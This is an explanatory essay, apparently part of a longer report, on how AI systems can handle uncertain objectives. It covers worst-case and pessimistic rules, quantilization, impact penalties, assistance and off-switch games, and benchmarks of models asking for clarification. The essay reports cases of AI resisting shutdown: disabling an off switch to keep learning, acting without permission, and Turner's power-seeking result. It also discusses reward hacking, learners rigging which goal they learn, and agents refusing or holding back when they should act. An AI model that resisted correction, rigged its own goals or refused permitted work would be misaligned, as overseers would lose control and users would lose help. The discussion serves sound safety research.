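The worst-case rule chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. For the reserve, that plan is taking down the fences, which guarantees 20 points under every reading but averages 9.5 points less than the pens. The rule ignores the probabilities, so it would make the same choice if there were a one-in-a-million chance that the warden meant wildness.

Armstrong thinks this is a serious fault. Suppose only one of a trillion trillion possible necessities is real. A rule that takes the minimum treats all of them as essential, so if one is missing, the rule will sacrifice almost any amount of ordinary goods for a tiny chance of restoring it. The rule also works badly for ordinary goods, because it concentrates on whichever is lowest, even though people would happily trade some of one for more of another. The two rules behave much alike for potential disasters.

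More generally, he argues that any good reason for taking a minimum is also information about how bad some outcome would be. A designer can include that information in the average, which then determines how much to give up to avoid the outcome. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since he designed the average carefully but simply took a minimum over the same functions. He also allows that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs, in which case a crude rule could be safer in practice.

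A comment on the post describes a case where guarding against the worst case seems right. A vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has buried landmines in places the driver can't predict. Suppose there are two roads and one mine. A driver who thinks both roads are equally likely to be mined will take the faster one, so an opponent who expects this will mine it. The driver does better by choosing at random, and to work out how often to take each road, the driver has to consider the worst place the mine could be. The equal probabilities were wrong because the opponent anticipated the driver's choice.

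An AI that is uncertain about its goal has no obvious opponent, since the warden isn't choosing a meaning to spite it. But Demski points out that the AI's own search can produce an adversary, such as a subprogram with aims of its own, and that reasoning as if there were an opponent is a useful way to get stronger guarantees. Even without such a subprogram, a wide search for high scores can have a similar effect, because it tends to find the plans whose scores are most mistaken.

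### A worst case over plausible objectives

Much depends on which objectives the worst-case rule has to consider. If they include everything imaginable, every plan has a terrible worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider only objectives that have a given correlation $r$ with the written one, measured on the situations that arise when a trusted reference policy is in charge. They prove that a new policy must beat the reference policy, by the true objective, by at least

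$$r\,P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

Here $P$ is the new policy's average score on the written objective, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's. The result is in standard deviations of the true reward.

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and a policy scores 2. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the guaranteed improvement is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. If the policy gets the same score by behaving much more strangely, so that $\chi^2$ is 20, the guarantee falls to 1.2 − 0.8 × 4 = −2, and the policy could be far worse than the reference. In this setting, guarding against the worst case means seeking a high score while staying close to familiar behaviour.

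Liu and colleagues tested the rule on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control, a tomato-watering game and the training of a language model. It had better worst-case scores than an earlier method that also penalises unfamiliar behaviour, and did about as well as that method on the true objective. In the language-model test, combining several reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy. A second version of the rule assumes that the designer knows every feature that matters but not how much each one matters. This version's advantage shrank when the true objective depended on features that were absent from training.

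The weak point is that nobody knows the correlation in advance, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best value. They tried several and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The guarantee also doesn't cover actions the reference policy never takes.

### Ignoring the least likely possibilities

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose a rule between averaging and a full worst case. Their agent is uncertain about how the world works, including what earns reward. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until together they exceed a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best:

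$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it keeps, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is correct. If we apply the same rule to the reserve readings with $\beta = 0.75$, the system keeps survival and low suffering, which together have a probability of 0.8. It sends out the vet team, whose worst score under those two readings is 45. It does not protect wildness, because that reading falls outside the cutoff. With $\beta = 0.85$, the system keeps all three readings and takes down the fences.

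The agent also has a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action for it. The agent hands over a decision when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst case of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over a decision. It can also do better, as in one example where the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a coin, but heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

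The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, the agent's list includes a model that matches the real world exactly until $E$ happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Nothing the agent sees before $E$ can rule this model out. As long as the model stays in the set, causing $E$ has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or turns to the mentor. If $w_E$ is the initial probability of that model, the chance that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

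$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If $w_E$ is one in a thousand, then $\beta = 0.99999$ gives a chance of at least 99%. With $\beta = 0.99$ the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, though the theorem requires that a program of limited complexity could detect it.

The rule treats good and bad new events alike. The reserve's first vaccination campaign is as unprecedented as its first poisoned waterhole, so the mentor may have to start the campaign. The theorem doesn't cover harmful events that have already happened once. The agent is also a theoretical ideal that computers could run only with very simple models of the world.

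Simpler versions of pessimism are practical. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested one on best-of-N selection in *From Curiosity to Caution*. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes $N$ answers and a second model, the reward model, picks one. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from each answer's score.

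The experiments used a small language model and up to 512 answers per question. On school mathematics problems, accuracy from choosing by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On a set of harder reasoning problems, which the small network had not trained on, the reward model's accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Adding the penalty raised the final figure to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so a measure that is bad enough is better ignored than used cautiously.

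*Whether or Where?* (2026) explains why choosing from more answers can make the result worse. Once a system has $N$ answers, the effect of adding another depends mainly on how true quality changes around the top $1/N$ of scores (roughly the top 1% with 100 answers). A score can be a good guide to almost every answer and still mislead the system if quality falls among the few that score highest.

### Choosing at random from good ordinary plans

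Quantilization limits how hard a system optimises its objective without changing the objective. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). The system starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as things people have done in the same job. It ranks them by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

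Suppose earlier wardens chose the pens 5% of the time, the vet team 25%, the fences 30% and saving the budget 40%. A system with $q = 0.5$ ranks these choices by average score and keeps the top half, which includes every choice of the pens or the vet team and two thirds of the choices of the fences. It therefore picks the pens 10% of the time, the vet team 50% and the fences 40%. It averages about 31.5 points, compared with 24.4 for copying the wardens and 36 for always choosing the pens.

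If a system picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of actions, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If one ordinary plan in a thousand would secretly poison a waterhole, a system that picks from the top tenth will choose such a plan at most once in a hundred times. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one, where the pick is very likely to be safe. Repeated choices weaken this protection. Over ten separate choices, each from the top tenth, a harmful sequence could become up to ten billion times as likely as in ordinary behaviour.

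Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when the method gives the best guarantee. Let $U$ be the written objective, and let $k$ be the most hidden harm that ordinary behaviour causes on average. If actions can have hidden harms but no hidden benefits, the true value is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

where the average of $U$ is over the system's own choices. No other way of choosing among the ordinary actions has a better guarantee. If there is instead a limit on how bad the hidden harms can be but none on the benefits, a system gets a better guarantee either from plain optimisation or from copying people. If there is no limit in either direction, only copying gives any guarantee. For example, wardens may prevent a great deal of poaching by drinking tea with the village elders. If nobody included this in the objective, the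 top-scoring plans may leave it out.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so the optimising system leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimiser in all three games. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did much better than imitating human players in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee.

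Quantilization also depends on a suitable collection of ordinary actions, which may not exist for a new kind of task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the method to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safeguard, because it limits the system's planning even where the objective is fine. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the rule when it improves itself or builds a new agent.

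Demski nevertheless values one feature of quantilization, which is that a system can safely optimise harder the more certain it is about its objective. A designer could use a small $q$ for a well-understood task and a large one for a vague instruction.

### Keeping every reading within reach

If the system expects to learn more, it can avoid actions that would prevent it from carrying out some reading of the instruction later. On the reserve, this favours saving the budget, which has the lowest average in the table. Suppose the system will learn next month what the warden meant, and that waiting loses 10 points. It can then choose the best plan for that reading, which is worth 90, 35 or 30 points. The average is 61.5, well above the 36 from building pens now. If the information never comes, the system has given up 21 points by waiting.

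Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, turn this idea into a rule for a household robot. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest that she prefers cake. The robot measures how much each action would reduce its ability to serve the possible objectives:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\; 0\big)\big]$$

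$Q_r(s,a)$ is the total reward the robot can expect under objective $r$ if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts well afterwards. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The robot chooses the action that maximizes expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the impact, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is.

Both toast and cake start with dough. Suppose each is equally likely to be what Alice wants, the right one is worth 1 point, and $\lambda$ is 1. Turning flour into dough keeps both options open, so the robot does it. Baking the cake then has an expected reward of 0.5, but it also rules out the toast, which is an impact of 0.5, so the total is 0. Waiting scores 0.5 if we ignore the penalty for delay, so the robot stops after making the dough.

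The researchers tested seven ways of combining the two sources of evidence in a small simulated kitchen, running each five times. In one test, one objective gave toast a reward of 1 and the other gave cake a reward between 0.01 and 0.7. A robot that simply added the two objectives always made toast. Robots using either version of the researchers' own method, which compares the behaviour each objective leads to, were the least likely to make toast. They usually made dough and stopped, but sometimes did nothing.

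Another test added pasta, which needs flour and can't be made from dough. Each objective gave pasta 1 point and its top-scoring dish 3. Some methods assumed that the truth lay somewhere between the two objectives, so they made dough and could no longer make pasta. Others allowed for the possibility that both objectives scored their top dish too highly, so they kept the flour. The evidence doesn't show which approach is right. Allowing for more possibilities also has a drawback. One method didn't bake a cake even when both sources favoured it, because the method left some chance that cake was bad.

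Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, with the main version of their method, following any objective the robot considers plausible is no worse for Alice than following the worse of the two original objectives. This guarantee is weak if both are bad. The comparison with doing nothing also doesn't count harm that happens while the system waits. On the reserve, for example, an antelope that dies for lack of a vet would add nothing to the penalty.

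*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a related method that protects objectives nobody has suggested. It penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. The penalty made agents more careful even when the other goals were random. Turner also analyses a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after it has started work. The AI's best strategy is to maximise its average performance over the plausible objectives. So a system that averages will hold back by itself if it knows that it will learn more and some of its actions are irreversible.

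Keeping options open can be dangerous in a powerful system. Turner proves that, in a range of situations, staying switched on and gaining control over the future best serve most objectives, because both leave more options available. Turner's penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. The formula for the household robot counts only losses, so a robot that disabled its off switch would not be penalized.

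## When should it ask, and will it keep listening?

The system can ask the warden what the instruction meant instead of relying only on the probabilities it already has. The value of information is the most it should give up to get the answer. We find this limit by comparing the best the system can do without the answer with the best it can do with it, after accounting for what it gave up.

Suppose again that the system has 100 units, that serving a reading has no fixed cost, and that money spent on one reading does nothing for the others. If value grows as the square root of spending, the best split without an answer is worth $\sqrt{38}$, or about 6.16, on average. If the system instead spends $c$ units on getting a full and truthful answer, it can put everything that remains into the intended reading, whichever one that is. Asking is better as long as

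$$\sqrt{100 - c} > \sqrt{38}$$

so the answer is worth up to 62 units. If value is proportional to spending, the best plan without an answer is to spend everything on survival, which is worth 50 on average. With an answer the system gets $100 - c$, so the answer is worth up to 50 units.

The answer is worth more in the square-root case, even though the system can already hedge there. The last units of money achieve little in that case, so giving them up loses less value. Half the budget still produces 71% of the value.

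For a budget $B$ and probabilities $p_i$, the two limits are $B(1 - \sum_i p_i^2)$ and $B(1 - \max_i p_i)$. They shrink as the system becomes more confident in one reading. With a budget of 100 units and probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, they are 18.5 and 10 units. Evidence that eliminates an unlikely reading hardly reduces the need to ask. For example, the news about the vet, which nearly ruled out wildness, lowers the first limit only to 54.5 units and leaves the second at 50.

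### What makes an answer worth less

Real answers are seldom full, truthful and immediate. The table shows how much difference this makes when value is proportional to spending, assuming that a wrong answer is equally likely to name either of the other two readings.

| What the system gets by asking | Most it should pay |
|---|---|
| A full and truthful answer at once | 50 |
| The same answer, after a delay that loses 10% of the value | 44.4 |
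| The same answer, after a delay that loses half the value | 0 |
| An answer that is right 80% of the time | 37.5 |
| An answer that is right 60% of the time | 16.7 |
| An answer that is right 45% of the time | 0 |
| A full answer half the time, and otherwise "I don't know" | 33.3 |
| Only whether the warden meant wildness | 28.6 |

Information only has value if it could change what the system does. An answer that is right 45% of the time still carries some information, but it has no value here because the system would put its money into survival whatever the warden said.

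Questions also annoy people. They take up the warden's time, which we could subtract from the benefit of asking. Less obviously, a warden who gets twenty questions a day may start approving things without reading them, so each question makes later answers less reliable.

A warden who has never thought about lame antelope may make up an answer on the spot instead of admitting they don't know, and a differently worded question might have led to a different answer. If the system treats that answer as a settled preference, it may become confident about something the warden never decided.

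### Assistance games

An assistance game turns these considerations into a single problem. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. As *AssistanceZero* sets it out, the two try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, and $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the machine. The person's goal $\theta$ is hidden from the machine, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Asking a question is one of the machine's possible actions, and it asks when the expected gain from better later actions exceeds the reward lost by asking, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule about when to ask.

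The usual way of training chatbots rewards replies that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* argues that this discourages questions, because a person rates each reply separately, and that it can reward deception, because people sometimes rate bad work highly. In an assistance game, the AI's reward depends on the person's real goal, so the AI gains nothing by fooling the person.

### Why an uncertain machine lets people correct it

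Switching a machine off also gives it information. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot considering one action. The action is worth $U$ to a person, but the robot doesn't know $U$. Being off is worth 0. The robot can act at once and prevent the person from intervening, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

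A person who always chooses correctly will allow the action when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is higher. The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative.

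The plan to breed the reserve's animals in pens averaged 36 points, even though it scored −100 for wildness. If the warden can veto the plan, the −100 becomes 0 and the average rises to 56. The system gains 20 points by letting the warden decide, although it would have built the pens if it couldn't ask.

The robot gains from waiting only because the person's decision depends on $U$. If lightning were as likely to shut the robot down as the person was, the robot would learn nothing from the shutdown and would have no reason to allow it.

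The result needs several conditions:

- The machine is trying to maximise the person's payoff.
- The person is good at judging the action.
- Waiting costs nothing.
- The person knows everything relevant that the machine knows.
- The machine has no other way to learn what the person wants.

Suppose the warden makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever reading is right. Letting the warden decide on the pens is then worth $56(1-e) - 20e$, which falls below 36 once $e$ is above about 26%. A system with this information would build the pens without permission. It would also do so if waiting lost more than 20 points.

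Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The robot's gain from waiting is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty raises the first term if people are at all sensible. A robot that is confident and expects people to overrule it by mistake has a large second term. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is in this position, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

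A machine does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making it extremely uncertain makes it less useful, because it can no longer identify which actions are worth proposing. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its example, an assistant has some code that should delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

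| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 running | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 running | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. So even though the user never makes a mistake and has the same goals as the assistant, the assistant acts without asking half the time under the best arrangement.

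The assistant could also tell the user which code it has. The user would then approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions. But with more limited communication, the assistant may defer less than it did with none. Giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can have the same effect.

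They also prove that a machine with all the person's information never needs to defer. This is their most worrying result when the machine is very capable.

### Attempts to make the games practical

Exact solutions to assistance games need so much computation that early studies used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* scales the approach up to the game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. A standard learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training almost every block it placed was wrong. The new method trains a network to predict the plan and the player's next moves, then uses those predictions to search for good actions.

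With simulated players, the new assistant built about 26% of the house itself and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the rest of the extra blocks.

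This shows that a machine can act usefully when the user could have any of an enormous number of goals. It is weaker evidence about shutdown, because the player had no off switch and a wrong block is easy to remove. *AssistanceZero* proposes a similar method for language models, in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a machine can also be impossible to correct because it reads people too literally. In their block-building example, two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. One shape needs two more blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top. A literal robot interprets each move as if the person were working alone. If the person puts a block at the side, which fits both shapes, the robot's probability for the first shape rises from $b$ to at most

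$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ starts at 0.25, it only reaches 0.4, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person can't prevent this by putting a block on top instead, since that fits only the second shape. Whenever $b$ starts below one third, no move by the person can get the first shape built.

A robot avoids this problem if it expects people to choose moves that reveal their goal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so the robot infers that a block at the side means the first shape. This takes one step and little computation, whatever the robot's starting probabilities. The method only applies when every goal has its own signal and people lose nothing by sending it. On the reserve, a warden who wanted low suffering might have no action that would rule out survival as the goal.

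### Fully updated deference

A machine gains from deferring to a person because the person can teach it something. The main objection to relying on this gain is that it disappears once the machine has learned everything it expects to learn. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose the warden reaches for the off switch. The system expects 50 points if it acts on its best guess, and 60 if it lets the warden switch it off and manage the reserve by hand, whichever reading is right. But it could also disable the switch, watch the warden for a month to find out which reading is right, and then achieve 95 points. The off-switch game leaves this option out because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

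If the system's list of readings is right, the warden would gain from this too, since 95 is more than 60. The danger is that the list may be wrong, as in the earlier example, where the warden wanted to stop disease spreading to the cattle next door. That goal wasn't on the list, and the evidence left the system 80% sure that the goal was survival. If the warden tries to switch it off, the system can only treat this as evidence for one of its three readings or as a mistake by the warden, and another month of watching would not reveal that the warden's real goal is missing from the list.

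Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell replied that a machine could only become certain of a terrible objective if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. If it started with a broad enough list of possible objectives, it would stay uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. It would need permission even to "do nothing and keep observing" unless that was sure to be harmless, since it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Russell added that if the list lacked the true objective but included one that gave people 99.9% of the same benefit, people would probably still do far better than on their own.

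Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining objectives. Because it can predict this, it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far from human values. If someone found a perfect rule, the machine would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them change the rule.

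Astral Codex Ten traces the disagreement to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. The off-switch result shows that a machine with a sound way of learning will accept correction while it still has something to learn from the person, which leaves that question open. An assistant that sees little of its user's life could still have something to learn for most of the time it is in use.

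The objection is right about a machine that learns in an unsound way, because it stops deferring just when people most need to correct it. Such a flaw would be hard to rule out, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of observed behaviour can establish which parts of it reflect a person's goals and which reflect their errors. Leaving some uncertainty that no evidence could resolve wouldn't help, because the machine would average over it. Russell's point about 99.9% is reasonable for a machine with modest powers, but it depends on small errors in an objective staying small under strong optimisation.

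So uncertainty about goals is a good reason to expect a machine to defer while it is still learning, but it is a poor substitute for an off switch that works whatever the machine has learned. Some recent proposals aim for such a switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utility functions is enough to make a machine accept correction in Garber and colleagues' version of the game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach ranks its utilities in strict order and doesn't require uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result assumes a machine that already tries to serve a person's interests, and that building one is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts changes to it.

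### Learners that choose their own lesson

A system may keep asking questions and still not learn what people want, because it can choose questions that lead to convenient answers. If it will be scored on whatever reading the warden confirms, it has a reason to ask, "You want as many alive as possible, don't you?" *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) described an early version of the problem, in which an agent that is updating its values is also selecting them.

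In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ran a test with a simulated child choosing a career. The child moves around a small grid. A pile of money one step north is worth 10 points if the right career is banking, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 point if the right career is medicine. Every step costs 0.1 points. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and the first parent the child reaches names the right career. If the child asks neither, it weights the two careers equally.

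The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual learner, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. Both learners know the probabilities of the parents' answers in advance.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
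| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and does as he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows what its mother will say. But banking becomes its goal only once she has said it, so it makes a five-step trip to hear the answer. Going straight to the money would have scored 0.4 points more under both careers. In the second case, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids them. By its own accounting, it earns 4.9 points (half of 10, minus 0.1). In the third case, it asks the father because he is closer, although he disagrees with the mother half the time.

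Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In an unriggable process, this average is the same whatever the learner does:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $R$ is a reward function. The same must hold from any point partway through a history. The first two cases in the table are riggable. The third is unriggable, because either parent is equally likely to give either answer, but the learner still goes to the wrong parent.

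Another of their examples shows how badly an unriggable process can go wrong. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it aims for the other side to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

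A stronger condition rules this out. In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function depends only on facts about the world $\mu$ that the learner's actions can't change:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The learner can find out which world it is in, but it can't affect which goal is right in that world. The last case in the table meets this condition, because both parents report the same fact. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

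Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable, so that the learner can't steer what it learns, by basing it on what would have happened without the learner's interference. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a machine told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The machine can write its own goal in the envelope. If its goal is instead what people *would have* written had they never turned it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

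On the reserve, the system's goal could be whatever the warden would have said last Monday if the system had not been running. This stops the system from steering the warden, but the goal also ignores anything the warden learns from the system's later discoveries. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer has to settle a great deal in advance. Even "asking a parent" needs a definition of "asking" and of "parent". It is therefore hard to build a machine that people can keep correcting but that can't influence their corrections.

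### When there is nobody left to ask

An instruction can outlast the person who gave it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider an extreme case in which institutions run by AI pursue a goal for millions of years. They assume that AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They also assume that people can align it with a goal, which they think is likely given enough time and effort.

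Their main suggestion for settling what a goal meant is to store the goal as one or more minds. These could be digital copies of human brains, or AI systems designed to interpret an aim such as preserving democracy. When an unclear case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy, tells it what it needs to know and asks for a judgement. The copy has had no chance to drift from the original values, except through what it learns about the case.

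That exception matters if the world has changed a lot. Suppose that, centuries from now, the system on the reserve could alter the antelope so that they felt less pain. A stored copy of the warden would have to learn about genetics and the reserve's later history before it could give a view, and the choice of what to tell it first might affect the answer. Finnveden and colleagues propose several checks:

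- The institution starts many copies and gives them different summaries, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. The copies can discuss the case and advise on how to brief further copies.
- Less-informed copies question the better-informed ones and look for any breach of a rule they never wanted broken. They need a high bar for objecting, because a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible.
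- If the copies still disagree, the institution picks an option that is not the best but is definitely not catastrophic.

The other AI systems in the institution would try to do what these judges would tell them to do, instead of each keeping its own version of the goal. A system built this way has a reason to ask when it meets an unfamiliar case, which a system with only roughly the right values might not have.

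Varying the briefings tests whether the route to an answer determines the answer, as it did in the career example. It can't reveal a mistake that every copy shares. If the original warden wrongly believed that antelope feel little pain, all the copies would start with that belief and need good evidence to correct it. Persistent disagreement might also mean that the instruction never had a definite meaning for the new case. Restarting and resetting minds raises ethical problems, which Finnveden and colleagues describe as severe for human minds.

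An institution that wanted to avoid all drift could even stop investigating new technologies or philosophical ideas. Finnveden and colleagues note that this could keep a goal stable even if reflection would show the goal to be incoherent. Stopping would also preserve any misreading of the original instruction.

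## What do today's language models do with vague instructions?

Most language models pick one reading of a vague instruction and act on it without mentioning the others. Many can recognize the ambiguity when asked, but they seldom address it unprompted. Asking the user what they meant helps a lot if the user knows the answer.

### Noticing ambiguity but not asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film of *Annie*. The models had to answer the questions in one test and only say whether each question was ambiguous in another. Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without relevant Wikipedia passages.

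Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. But when they had to answer, they hardly ever asked which meaning the user intended. The Claude models asked most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

With the passages, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often and got no better at recognising ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer, instead of using it to look for other readings. If so, an agent with many files to consult might be especially prone to guess.

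These results probably overstate how well the models could identify ambiguity. Without the passages, several models called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from calling most questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly labelling about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. The answering test also told the models to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions, and a wrong guess about who played Annie does little harm. The models were also old; the newest tested from their developers were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5.

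### Do agents hold back at the right times?

*AgentAbstain* tests agents on pairs of tasks, because an agent that asked about everything would get full marks on a test made up only of vague requests. The tasks in each pair share a simulated workplace and differ in one detail. The agent should go ahead with one task but refuse or ask on the other, because of a problem such as missing information, a contradiction or a broken tool. It passes the pair only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%.

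The test covered 17 models and 263 pairs. The average score was 45.7%, and no model reached 60%. All 17 are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Passes both | Passes both when the action is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 28.1% |

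The last column covers instructions such as "finalize", where the agent can't tell which action the user wants. The Chinese model GLM-5 scored highest on these, at 53.3%.

Models that get better at tasks don't reliably get better at holding back. Newer Claude models held back correctly more often than their predecessors by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

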